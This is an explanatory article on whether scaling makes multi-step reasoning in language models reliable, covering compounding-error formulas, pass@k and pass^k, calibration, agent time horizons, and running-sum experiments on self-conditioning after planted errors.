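# Does scaling make multi-step AI reasoning reliable? The evidence on larger models, calibrated confidence and error correction

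## What reliability means in multi-step reasoning, and what the dispute is about

Multi-step reasoning means working out an answer through a series of steps, where later steps build on earlier ones. Examples include balancing a set of accounts and moving a company's records from one database to another. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can do much of this work. But a model that can do every step correctly in isolation can still get the whole task wrong, simply because the task has many steps. Researchers and AI companies disagree about how to fix this. Some expect larger models and more computing power to remove these failures, while others think developers must train models differently or build checks around them.

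*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) shows the failure in a task designed to need no planning or outside knowledge. The model's prompt holds a dictionary pairing common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. Each turn names one word, and the model must look up its number, add it to a running total and write the new total. If "river" stands for 42 and "stone" for −17, the correct outputs are 42 and then 25. All but the smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. Yet within 15 turns even the best of them, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. These models had to answer without writing out any working, and much of the dispute is about what changes when they are allowed to.

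### Three things called scaling

"Scaling" means adding parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), data or compute. In arguments about reliability the word covers three quite different operations.

One approach is to build a larger model and train it to predict more text, a stage that developers call pretraining. They track it with pretraining loss, or the related measure perplexity, which shows how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that this number does not depend on the reinforcement learning that comes afterwards. Pretraining is still producing gains. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's loss on its own code has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through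 2025. But better training methods also lower the loss, so that acceleration is not evidence about size alone.

Longer thinking lets the model produce more tokens (pieces of words) before it answers, without changing the model itself. The technical name is *inference-time scaling*, which *Improving reasoning at inference time via uncertainty minimisation* (2026) defines as extra computation during generation instead of training.

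Reinforcement learning changes the model again after pretraining. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs SSI, described the process to Patel in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. Developers give the model a problem, and it produces perhaps thousands of actions or thoughts before reaching a solution. A grader scores the solution, and that score is used as the training signal for every action along the way. Sutskever believes that OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 were made this way. Both are thinking models, meaning that developers trained them by reinforcement learning to write out reasoning before they answer. If the grader gives 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else, the reward is correctness-only; papers usually call this set-up RLVR.

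The three operations do not always change together. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the thinking model o3. Their pretraining losses were about the same, but their capability scores were 127 and 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Better text prediction therefore cannot explain the gap. But the comparison does not separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of longer thinking, because o3 also uses more tokens on an answer.

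This matters because, if thinking models turn out to be steadier on long tasks, both sides could cite that finding as support. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible explanations for why a thinking model might be less affected by its earlier errors. One is that reinforcement learning favours getting the task right, whereas pretraining favours the likeliest continuation of a text, and a text full of mistakes may well continue with more mistakes. On that account, the new training objective produced the improvement, and compute only made that training possible. The rival explanation is that the set-up drops the model's reasoning from earlier turns, so old errors have less influence on the new turn. If that is the reason, a developer might get much of the benefit without new training by trimming the history that an ordinary model sees.

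Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, would count the first of these explanations as scaling. In an interview with Patel, *We are near the end of the exponential*, he listed the ingredients of progress, including an objective that keeps working as compute grows, and gave pretraining and reinforcement learning as two examples. He called it "a red herring" to treat the two as different in how they come to generalise. Sutskever, however, said of the compute now used for reinforcement learning, "I wouldn't even call it scaling." The dispute is therefore partly about what counts as scaling, and whether scaling makes models reliable has no clear answer until someone specifies which operation they mean.

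### Accuracy and reliability

Accuracy is the average share of tasks that a system gets right. Reliability is how dependably it succeeds across repeated runs, reworded requests and long tasks. The difference matters most for agents, which are models that run in a loop with tools, because their outputs are actions with consequences. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* notes that any test of an agent also tests its harness, the software that passes along the model's tool requests and returns the results. The guide judges an agent by the state it leaves behind, so an agent that says it has booked a flight fails if the airline's database holds no reservation.

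An ordinary benchmark gives the same average score of 80% to a predictable agent, which always solves the same 80% of tasks and always fails the rest, and an erratic agent, which has an 80% chance of solving each task on every attempt. Two other measures distinguish them.

pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, took the measure from earlier work and set the standard way of estimating it. They were testing Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing programs, and they had automatic tests that could pick a working program out of a pile of broken ones. Codex solved 28.8% of their problems with one attempt each and 70.2% with a hundred.

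pass^k (read "pass hat k") is the chance that all k attempts succeed. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, introduced it for customer-service agents, where a company cannot run a refund request five times and keep the best outcome.

Over five attempts the two agents look like this:

| | Average accuracy | pass^5 | pass@5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable agent | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Erratic agent | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.9997 |

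The erratic agent's figures are 0.8⁵ and 1 − 0.2⁵. The predictable agent gets the same result each time it repeats a task, so its figures don't change. Any other agent with an 80% average falls between these two, so an agent with 80% accuracy can have a pass^5 anywhere from 0.33 to 0.80.

In practice nobody knows an agent's true chance on a task, and testers have to estimate it from a limited number of runs. If a task has n runs and c of them succeed, the estimators that Yao and colleagues give are:

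pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Testers compute each value separately for each task, then average over tasks. With 8 successes in 10 runs, 28 of the 45 possible pairs of runs contain two successes, so pass^2 is 28/45, or 0.62. Only one pair contains two failures, so pass@2 is 44/45, or 0.98. Squaring the observed 80% would give 0.64, which is slightly too high. Averaging over tasks before taking powers is a worse mistake, because it would give both agents a pass^5 of 0.33 and hide the difference the measure is meant to detect.

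A high pass@k is useful only if something can tell the good attempt from the bad ones. Chen and colleagues make this explicit by describing pass@k as the score of the best attempt, chosen by an oracle that already has the tests. The erratic agent is nearly perfect with such a checker but poor without one. For an agent like that, much of the dispute about reliability is about where the checker comes from.

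Neither measure covers everything that people mean by reliability. In τ-bench, a simulated user rewords its messages in every trial, so pass^k reflects some variation in wording, but it does not separate that effect from the agent's own randomness. It also does not show what happens when a tool breaks. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures the effects of rewording and tool faults separately. Both pass@k and pass^k also measure only outcomes. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) applies a stricter standard, under which a right answer that follows from invalid reasoning is still a failure. But it counts a system as behaving reliably when it detects a gap in its own reasoning and hands the case to a person, whereas pass^k would usually count that run as a failure.

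### Calibration and discrimination

Handing over the doubtful cases requires a way to identify them. Developers can ask a model to give a numerical confidence for each answer, and that number can be good or bad in two separate ways.

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the actual success rate. In a perfectly calibrated model, 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence are right. Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

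A model that assigns 80% confidence to every answer and gets 80% of them right is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5 because its confidence is the same for correct and incorrect answers. If it assigns 80% to every step in a fifty-step chain, those scores give no reason to recheck step 31 before step 12.

The Brier score depends on both qualities. It is the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), averaged over answers, and lower is better. It is a proper scoring rule, so a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true probability that its answer is right. If that probability is 0.8, stating 0.8 gives an expected score of 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16, while stating either 1.0 or 0.6 gives 0.20. A reward for correctness alone lacks this property because it does not depend on stated confidence.

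Three invented models, each right on 80 answers out of 100, show how these measures relate:

| Stated confidence | Calibrated? | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% on every answer | Yes | 0.5 | 0.16 |
| 99% on every right answer, 90% on every wrong one | No | 1 | 0.16 |
| 95% on 80 answers (76 right), 20% on the other 20 (4 right) | Yes | 0.875 | 0.07 |

The top two models have almost the same Brier score for opposite reasons, so the score alone is not enough to identify what is wrong with each. One fault is also easier to fix. Anyone who notices the pattern in the model that reports 99% or 90% can set a cut-off between the two values and catch every error. No such adjustment helps with the model that always reports 80%, because its confidence is the same whether it is right or wrong.

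### Who holds which position

Amodei makes the clearest case that scaling suffices. Speaking to Patel in early 2026, he restated a hypothesis from 2017 that clever new methods matter very little compared with raw compute, plenty of broad data, long training and an objective that scales. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, emphasizes pretraining more. He argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that the field's many other methods mostly harness intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data. But he concedes in the same post, as Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) note in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, that perplexity does not capture advances made outside pretraining.

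These claims are about capability in general. Applied to reliability, they imply that pass^k and AUROC should rise with accuracy even if nobody targets them. Amodei has one doubt, about tasks whose results are hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel. This matters for reliability because reinforcement learning requires results that can be graded.

A middle group accepts that scaling helps but identifies specific problems it does not solve. Rabanser and colleagues hold that greater capability does not automatically bring greater reliability, so evaluators have to measure the two separately. *Lost in Context* (2026) similarly argues that scaling has widened the range of problems models can solve, but that failures of calibration and effort persist even when a model has the ability a task requires. Sinha and colleagues only partly fit this group, since they make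 an economic case for continued scaling but also describe a weakness that larger models still have. This position is the easiest to test because it predicts that accuracy will rise while some named measure lags behind.

Those who want something new disagree about what it should be. In the interview with Patel, Sutskever says that models generalise far worse than people do, and gives the example of a user who asks a model to fix a bug. The model introduces a second bug, and when the user points it out, the model apologises and brings back the first. Sutskever expects value functions to help, because they estimate partway through a task whether it is going well, so training need not wait for the final score. But Sutskever also thinks that developers could do anything a value function can do without one, only more slowly, so it is not the missing piece. Yann LeCun went further in a 2023 slide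 headed "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". Sinha and colleagues cite the slide for its assumptions that errors compound at a constant rate and that nothing repairs them.

Other researchers propose specific changes to training. *Quantifying the Stability of Multi-Step Reasoning via Error Amplification* (2026) observes that standard fine-tuning does not explicitly control how errors build up from step to step, and adds a penalty that does. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) trains a model to write special steps that flag the previous step as wrong and replace it. If these researchers are right, a model trained with either change should beat an equally large model trained without it, and perhaps a larger one.

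Another approach is to leave the model's training unchanged and detect errors from outside the model. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026) proposes that an external monitor detect the error and insert a signal of doubt into the model's text, after which the model attempts the repair. Pan and colleagues draw on reliability engineering, the study of failures in machines and industrial systems, to recommend independent verification and limits on an agent's permissions that the agent cannot waive. An engineer who takes this view can accept everything Amodei expects from scaling and still want the checks, because a lower failure rate does not show which runs failed.

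## The mathematics of compounding errors

The simplest model of a long task is a chain of t steps that all have to be right. Let p be the step accuracy, the probability of getting a single step right. Suppose that p is the same at every step, that mistakes at different steps are independent, and that no mistakes are corrected. The probability of getting all t steps right is then p^t.

To find how long a task can be before success drops to some rate s, set p^t = s and take logarithms. This gives the horizon length:

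H_s = ln(s) / ln(p)

| Step accuracy | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success | Steps at 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 | 2 | under 1 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 0.999 | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 0.9999 | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

When the error rate e = 1 − p is small, the 50% horizon is close to 0.69/e, so halving the error rate doubles that horizon.

### One formula, two conclusions

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, presented the pessimistic conclusion on 24 March 2023 in a New York University debate, *Do language models need sensory grounding for meaning and understanding?*, and was still defending it in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*. He criticizes autoregressive models, which write one token at a time and use each token as part of the input for the next. A later version of his slide, in *Objective-Driven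 AI* (2024), defines e as the probability that any one token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability (1 − e)^n, and LeCun calls this "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

When the formula counts tokens instead of steps, the predicted chance of a correct answer falls quickly. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, calculates that it falls to 50% after about 70 tokens if e is 1%, and after about 700 tokens, roughly a page of text, if e is 0.1%.

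Sinha and colleagues use the same formula to argue for more scaling. Raising step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one percentage point, which would look like a plateau on a benchmark of short questions, but it makes the horizon ten times longer. A 50% horizon of 16 steps requires a step accuracy of 95.8%. Doubling the horizon to 32 steps requires 97.9%, then 98.9% for 64 and 99.5% for 128. Each gain in step accuracy is about half the one before, so task length can keep doubling steadily while these gains shrink.

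The two sides agree on the mathematics. As LeCun says, any fixed error rate e above zero drives the probability of success toward zero as tasks get longer, but practical tasks are finite. They disagree about how far e can fall and whether the formula describes real models. Its accuracy depends on how closely those models match its assumptions that the error rate is constant, errors are independent, and none are corrected.

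### Are errors constant and independent?

Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, argue that most tokens carry almost no risk, because grammar and the preceding text nearly determine them. Only "key" tokens, such as factual claims and logical connectives, depend on distant context, and the studies they draw on put these at 5% to 10% of text. With k key tokens out of n, their formula is:

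P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n−k)

If each of an answer's 1,000 tokens has a 1% error rate, the answer has a 0.004% chance of being correct. If only 90 of the tokens have that error rate and the rest are always correct, the chance is 40%.

But if key tokens remain 9% of the text as it grows longer, the decay is still exponential, only about eleven times slower. Avoiding exponential decay requires the number of key tokens to grow more slowly than the text. Arbuzov and colleagues hypothesize that it does, but acknowledge that nobody has yet measured k and the two error rates together on one benchmark. Their follow-up, *The Architecture of Errors* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues, 2026), also accepts that reliability remains hard wherever the number of hard decisions grows with the task. This is normal in multi-step work, since a ledger with twice as many entries needs twice as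 many additions. The two-rate model therefore answers LeCun well on long prose, but much less well on long tasks.

The error rate can also change with length, and here the evidence is worse for models than LeCun's formula. Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, had five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, repeat one simple operation N times. In one task the model moved every letter of a string one place along the alphabet. Constant, independent errors would produce exponential decay, and the data rejected that on all 19 combinations of model and task. Accuracy stayed high for short strings and then collapsed, at lengths between 7 and 344 depending on the combination. Hou and colleagues describe this with

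P(correct) = exp(−β₀ × N × α^(N−1))

where β₀ is the starting error rate and α is how much that rate grows with each added position. If β₀ is 0.001 and α is 1.05, accuracy is 98% at 10 positions, 58% at 50 and practically zero at 100. With no growth (α = 1) it would still be 90% at 100. Several other steep curves fit the data about as well, so the collapse is better established than this particular equation. The experiment also compares short problems with long ones, which leaves open whether a model gets worse as it goes along or handles a long problem worse from the start.

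Whether or not errors are independent, the chance of a flawless run equals the product of the chances of getting each step right, given that every earlier step was right. Sinha and colleagues found that models make more errors after seeing their own earlier errors, an effect they call self-conditioning. This does not lower the chance of a flawless run, because it starts only after the first mistake, but it can make a run harder to recover after that mistake. Errors that cluster in particular runs can increase the share of flawless runs. At an average error rate of 1% per step, independent errors leave 37% of 100-step runs flawless. If half the runs have no errors and the other half have a 2% error rate per step, the average is the same but 57% of runs are flawless.

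### What correction adds

Early on, LeCun's critics disputed the assumption that models don't correct their errors. In a LessWrong discussion, *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed*, one commenter pointed out that a model that writes out its reasoning can revise a wrong answer, so the chance of ending up wrong can fall as the text gets longer. Another replied that a model trained to imitate text needs examples of how to behave after its own unusual mistakes, and human writing contains few of them. This is a fair objection to relying on pretraining alone, but it has less force against reinforcement learning, where a model trains on its own attempts, including the bad ones.

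Suppose a check catches a fraction r of errors and repairs them before the next step uses them. The error rate per step falls from e to e(1 − r), so the horizon grows by a factor of about 1/(1 − r). Catching half the errors roughly doubles it. Catching 90% makes it about ten times longer, which takes a model with 99% step accuracy from 69 steps to 693 at 50% success. In theory, self-correction or an outside checker that catches 90% of errors therefore extends the horizon as much as a tenfold cut in the model's own error rate, and combining the two extends it about a hundredfold.

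The formula assumes that the check never makes a correct step wrong. If it does so for a fraction f of correct steps, the error rate becomes e(1 − r) + (1 − e)f. With e at 1% and r at 90%, an f of 0.1% cuts the horizon from 693 steps to 348. At an f of 1%, the horizon is 63 steps, which is worse than having no check. Because correct steps far outnumber wrong ones, a checker must rarely change correct steps as well as catch most of the wrong ones.

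Even with a good checker, an error rate of e(1 − r) per step makes the chance of success decay exponentially, because any uncaught error is fatal. Miranda proposes testing a different model, in which a run that has gone wrong has some chance c of getting back on course at each later step. The chance of being on course then levels off at c/(e + c) instead of falling to zero. With e at 1% and c at 10%, it settles at 91%, whereas without recovery it would be 37% after 100 steps and still falling. This model suits a mathematical proof, which the writer can revise until the end, but it suits an agent less well if one of the agent's steps is sending a payment.

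Correction also can't help a model that never learned the right step. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) distinguishes accumulating errors from failures caused by teacher forcing, the practice of showing a model the correct earlier tokens throughout training. In its example, a model must find a path through a graph, and the first step is the difficult one. If d paths lead out of the starting point, the trained model picks the right one only 1 time in d. This failure does not depend on length. The paper argues that running the model inside a backtracking procedure may fix accumulating errors but cannot fix this failure.

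### The half-life of an agent

Real tasks do not come divided into equal steps. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, gets around this by measuring length in the time a person would need. The data come from METR, an organisation that tests AI models and reports each one's time horizon, the length of task it can complete at a given success rate. Ord proposed that an agent has a constant hazard: for every minute of human work in the task, it has the same chance of failing, however far it has already got. Success then halves with every additional half-life, as with a radioactive atom:

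P(success) = 0.5^(t / T₅₀)

Here t is the time the task takes a human and T₅₀ is the agent's 50% time horizon. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. The 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon, the 99% horizon about 1/70 and the 99.9% horizon about 1/700. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which has a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, the formula gives an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, compared with METR's estimate of 15, and a 99% horizon of 51 seconds. Each extra "nine" of reliability requires the 50% horizon to grow tenfold, which would take about two years at the seven-month doubling time METR found.

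Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents were not very good at recovering from mistakes. By February 2026 he had changed his mind. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepts another researcher's fit of a Weibull curve, which has an extra parameter, k, for how the hazard changes over the task. The hazard is constant if k is 1, falls if k is below 1 and rises if k is above 1. The estimates of k were around 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for humans. Newer models had a lower hazard throughout the task, but their k hardly differed from that of older models.

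At high reliability, the estimated horizon depends heavily on the choice of curve. For an agent with a 50% horizon of one hour, a constant hazard implies a 99% horizon of 52 seconds, and a Weibull curve with k = 0.6 implies one of 3 seconds. METR's own curve, the log-logistic, fits the data slightly better than the Weibull but gives a 99% horizon about twenty times longer. Ord concludes that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain".

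The hazard may only appear to fall with task length because the average combines tasks with different constant hazards. If half of all tasks had a half-life of 10 minutes and the other half a half-life of 1,000 minutes, average success would be 75% on 10-minute tasks and 47% on 100-minute tasks. A single constant hazard that gave 75% at 10 minutes would give only 5% at 100 minutes. Ord raised this possibility in a 2025 footnote, and *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that the usual curves cannot rule it out.

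Zhao's solution is to use repeated runs of the same task. If the hazard is constant, succeeding twice at a one-hour task should be as likely as succeeding once at a two-hour task. If the hazard falls as the task goes on, two successes should be less likely, and if it rises, more likely. In METR's data, Zhao found no model with clear evidence of a falling hazard, and found evidence of a rising one for the five strongest models in the first data release. The second release was less clear, and the evidence of a rising hazard disappeared for all ten of its strongest models when Zhao kept only tasks that people had been timed on.

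All of this assumes that the first hour of a two-hour task is like a one-hour task. If longer tasks are harder per minute, the same data would appear even if nothing changes during a run. So the half-life is still a useful rule of thumb around 50% success, but it is weak evidence about how agents fail and a poor basis for predicting 99% success.

### Why some problems need written steps

The formulas so far assume that the model can do each step but sometimes makes mistakes. In his slides, LeCun also objects that these models perform a constant number of computational steps between input and output. Nearly all large language models are transformers, which pass the input through a fixed stack of layers to produce each token. The work within a layer happens in parallel, so a model that has to answer immediately can do only as many sequential operations as its layers allow.

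Theorists compare such a model to a circuit of fixed depth. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) starts from the earlier result that a transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. Circuits can solve these problems with a fixed number of layers, however long the input, and a reasonable number of simple gates, including gates that take a majority vote. Following a ball under one of five cups through a long series of swaps is almost certainly outside this class, though this result relies on standard conjectures that nobody has proved. The same is true of deciding whether a route connects two points in a network, an example that *Let Me Think!* (2025) also uses.

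Written reasoning removes the limit, because each token the model writes becomes input for another full pass through the layers. How much it helps depends on the number of tokens:

| Intermediate tokens allowed | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Problems in TC⁰ |
| Logarithmic in input length | Slightly more at most; still not connectivity in directed networks |
| Proportional to input length | Anything a finite-state machine can track, such as the cups |
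| Polynomial in input length | Exactly the problems a computer can solve in polynomial time |

The lower two rows assume a slightly idealised transformer, but the broad conclusion is secure. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) survey the field in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* and report that transformers with written reasoning are strictly more powerful than those without. *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (2026) cites a direct version of this result, in which T written steps are enough to simulate any circuit of T gates.

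Making a model wider adds parallel work, and *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) argues that no amount of it solves an inherently serial problem. Adding layers helps, but slowly. Longer reasoning adds far more sequential steps. A 100-layer model that writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning performs 100,000 layer operations in sequence, and no developer could build a model with that many layers.

The theorems show that suitable parameters exist, not that training will find them. They also do not account for slips, and every token of reasoning is another chance to make one. Not every failure without written reasoning comes from this barrier. Sinha and colleagues found that large models could add up only a few numbers when they had to answer immediately, even though, as they note, addition can in theory be done in parallel.

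The formulas also need numbers that researchers have to measure. For example, three agents could each complete half of their 69-step tasks for different reasons. One makes errors on 1% of steps and never repairs them. Another makes errors on 5% and repairs four out of five. The third starts with an error rate of 0.1%, which climbs steadily to 1.9% by the last step. If the same patterns continue to 138 steps, the first two will succeed about 25% of the time and the third only 7%. All three have the same success rate at 69 steps, so researchers have to vary the length and score each step to distinguish them.

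## Experiments that lengthen a simple task

Sinha and colleagues designed the running-sum task to separate planning (deciding which steps to take) from execution (carrying them out). Researchers can make it as long as they like and score every step. Booking a flight requires both planning and execution, so a failed booking does not show which went wrong. Sinha and colleagues suspected that models failed long puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi because they made mistakes in execution, even though they knew what to do. Other researchers had treated those failures as evidence that models cannot reason. The running-sum task tests only execution, because the dictionary supplies the knowledge and each new word is the next step of the plan.

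Three turns, with values from their own prompt, show how the scoring works. Suppose the model is off by one on the second turn:

| Turn | Word | Value | Correct total | Model's total | Step correct? | Run still flawless? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | alarm | 88 | 88 | 88 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | coach | −31 | 57 | 58 | No | No |
| 3 | doubt | −64 | −7 | −6 | Yes | No |

On turn 3 the model correctly adds −64 to its existing total, so that step counts as correct. For task accuracy, which is the share of runs with no mistakes so far, the run counts as a failure from turn 2 onwards. With both scores, researchers can tell an old error that the model carries forward from a new one.

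### Larger models last longer

Sinha and colleagues ran the task 100 times on each of seven models: Qwen3 with 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and Google's Gemma3 with 4, 12 and 27 billion. Only the two 4-billion-parameter models fell noticeably short of perfect on the first turn. In both families, larger models stayed accurate for more turns, and the gains did not seem to shrink with size, though four sizes are too few to establish a law. This is good evidence that larger models are more reliable, because neither more stored facts nor better planning could have produced the gains.

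Even so, Qwen3-32B's 50% horizon was less than 15 turns, whereas a constant step accuracy of 99% would give 69. Step accuracy must therefore have dropped during the run, and the turn-by-turn scores confirm this.

To find out why accuracy fell, Sinha and colleagues tested the parts of the task separately. Models were nearly perfect at looking up words and at adding pairs of numbers, even over many turns. When they were given the numbers and only had to keep a running total, their accuracy declined slowly. It declined much faster when they also had to look up each number. So the difficulty is keeping a running total while doing something else. Formatting errors account for a smaller part of the measured decline. Roughly one answer in ten broke the required format, and Qwen3-8B broke it more often because it tried to fit its working into the space for the answer.

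It is less clear why size helps with steps that smaller models can already do. Sinha and colleagues suggest that a larger model contains redundant circuits whose errors cancel out. They tried to imitate this by taking a majority vote over many answers from Gemma3-12B, which helped only slightly. But voting on finished answers is a poor imitation of redundancy inside a model, so this result doesn't settle whether their explanation is right.

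A later experiment on the same Qwen3 family shows how much the horizon depends on the kind of step. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) gave the models a ledger of 400 records. For each record, the model had to increase a counter by one, add two numbers and flag any code that had appeared before. Qwen3-8B made no counter errors in 8,000 steps, but its errors in flagging repeated codes rose from 0.19% per step in the first half of the ledger to 1.1% in the second. Size helped here too. Late in the ledger, the 14-billion-parameter model's error rate on repeated codes was about an eighth of the 8-billion model's. Counter failures did not fall steadily with size. The counter failed in 14 of 20 runs at 4 billion parameters, in none at 8 or 14 billion, and in 2 at 32 billion.

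Models from the same family can keep a simple counter correct for hundreds of steps but lose track of a running sum within fifteen. The number of steps a model can complete on one task is therefore a poor guide to how many it can complete on another, although accuracy generally declines as tasks get longer. *When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (2026) reports that accuracy on step-by-step arithmetic procedures, averaged across models, was about 43% lower at 95 steps than at 5.

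### Planting errors in the history

As a run gets longer, the model has more text to read, and more of that text consists of its own mistakes. Either change could lower step accuracy, and in an ordinary run the two occur together.

Sinha and colleagues separated the effect of length from the effect of earlier errors by replacing the model's earlier answers with artificial ones in the same format. They chose what share of these would be wrong and measured accuracy at turn 100. Any decline that remains when every earlier answer is correct comes from length. Because the length is fixed, any further decline as the share of wrong answers rises comes from the errors.

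Both effects appeared in the results. With a clean history, accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting level in the smaller models and improved with size. Three models with more than 200 billion parameters, Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, were almost perfect. With planted errors, accuracy fell in all of these models, and fell further as the share of errors rose. Larger models were no better protected, and Sinha and colleagues report that the effect grew with size. They suggest that self-conditioning comes from the same ability that lets a model learn from examples in its prompt. Larger models are better at continuing patterns, including a pattern of wrong totals.

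The experiment is convincing because it changes one thing at a time. But it does not explain why horizons are short, since self-conditioning starts only after the first mistake. Self-conditioning does the most harm in work where a single mistake would otherwise be tolerable. Another limitation is that the planted error rates can be much higher than a strong model's own error rate.

Serval found tentative evidence that errors can become more frequent even without earlier mistakes. In steps with an error-free history, Qwen3-8B wrongly flagged or missed repeated codes 3 times in 2,682 steps before the midpoint and 5 times in 385 after it. These counts are small, but they are consistent with the decline that Sinha and colleagues saw with error-free histories.

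Self-conditioning is also different from carrying a wrong number forward. In another test, Serval added 10 to the counter in one of the model's earlier lines. All 20 runs kept counting correctly from the wrong value, so every later total was wrong. Mehrotra, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Dude, Where's My State?*, saw something similar in tests of four models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.6. They limited how many earlier results a model could see while it worked through a chain of sums. One 64-step run contained 45 errors. In 19 of them, a number the model needed was missing, and in the other 26, the model correctly added numbers that were already wrong. None was a new arithmetic mistake, so better arithmetic would not have fixed any of them. In a separate recall task, restoring the missing result raised accuracy on the affected steps to 100%.

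### Why thinking models resist planted errors

Sinha and colleagues repeated the planted-error test on Qwen3's thinking models and found that accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. They offer the two explanations already mentioned, the change of training objective and the removal of old reasoning.

Their other tests only partly explain this. Written reasoning alone is not enough, since Gemma3 models that followed an instruction to think step by step still self-conditioned when the history contained flawed working. Leaving old reasoning out of the history can't be enough by itself either, because the ordinary models had also seen only bare answers from earlier turns and were badly affected. The useful comparison would be an ordinary model that reasons afresh on every turn with no old reasoning in view. Sinha and colleagues tried to set this up, but when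 they deleted the old working, the models copied the bare answers and stopped reasoning. Reinforcement learning had at least taught the Qwen3 models to keep reasoning when earlier turns showed none. Their reasoning also did not refer back to earlier answers, which may be why those answers did no harm.

In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) provide evidence that reinforcement learning does not automatically protect models against earlier mistakes. They trained three small models, with 2 to 4 billion parameters, on multiple-choice questions. Rewarding only correctness mostly gave little protection against wrong answers planted in earlier turns. Adding such planted mistakes to the training questions raised accuracy by 43% on average compared with ordinary training. The models were small and the questions short, so large thinking models might still gain resistance from ordinary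 training.

The same researchers also tested GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on problems about shapes, after planting wrong answers in each model's earlier turns. Accuracy fell in all three models, by 37% on average, including in Gemini, which was allowed up to 2,048 tokens of thinking. The planted answers were to the same question the model then had to answer, so it could fail by copying them, whereas the old totals in the running sum answer earlier questions. The safest reading is that thinking removed self-conditioning in Qwen3 models on the running sum, but that thinking models can still go wrong when their context already contains a wrong answer to the question.

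Removing a model's earlier reasoning from its context can also make it less accurate. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, Pai and Xian (2026) had OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, an open thinking model, compute MD5, a fixed procedure that turns a text into a 32-character code. This takes 196 tool calls in sequence, and the model must copy four large numbers accurately from one call to the next. With its earlier reasoning kept in context, the model got the code exactly right in 21 of the 34 runs that produced one on the main provider. Another 71 runs there produced no code, although these include some development runs that Pai and Xian stopped themselves. When they removed the earlier reasoning, the success rate fell sharply. Putting the same words into the model's visible messages did not restore it, so the model seems to depend on having its reasoning in the same place as in training.

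This is a much harder test of exact bookkeeping than the running sum, and some runs passed. It also means a developer cannot assume that a thinking model will do better with its old reasoning removed.

### Deleting history and asking for checks

If old errors cause new ones, an obvious remedy is to hide the old ones from the model. Sinha and colleagues let Gemma3-12B see only its most recent turns, and the fewer turns it saw, the longer it kept going. This works because the task requires only the last total and the next word. In a task where step 90 depends on something from step 12, the same cut would remove information the model needs. Even in the running sum, hiding the history does not correct a total that is already wrong.

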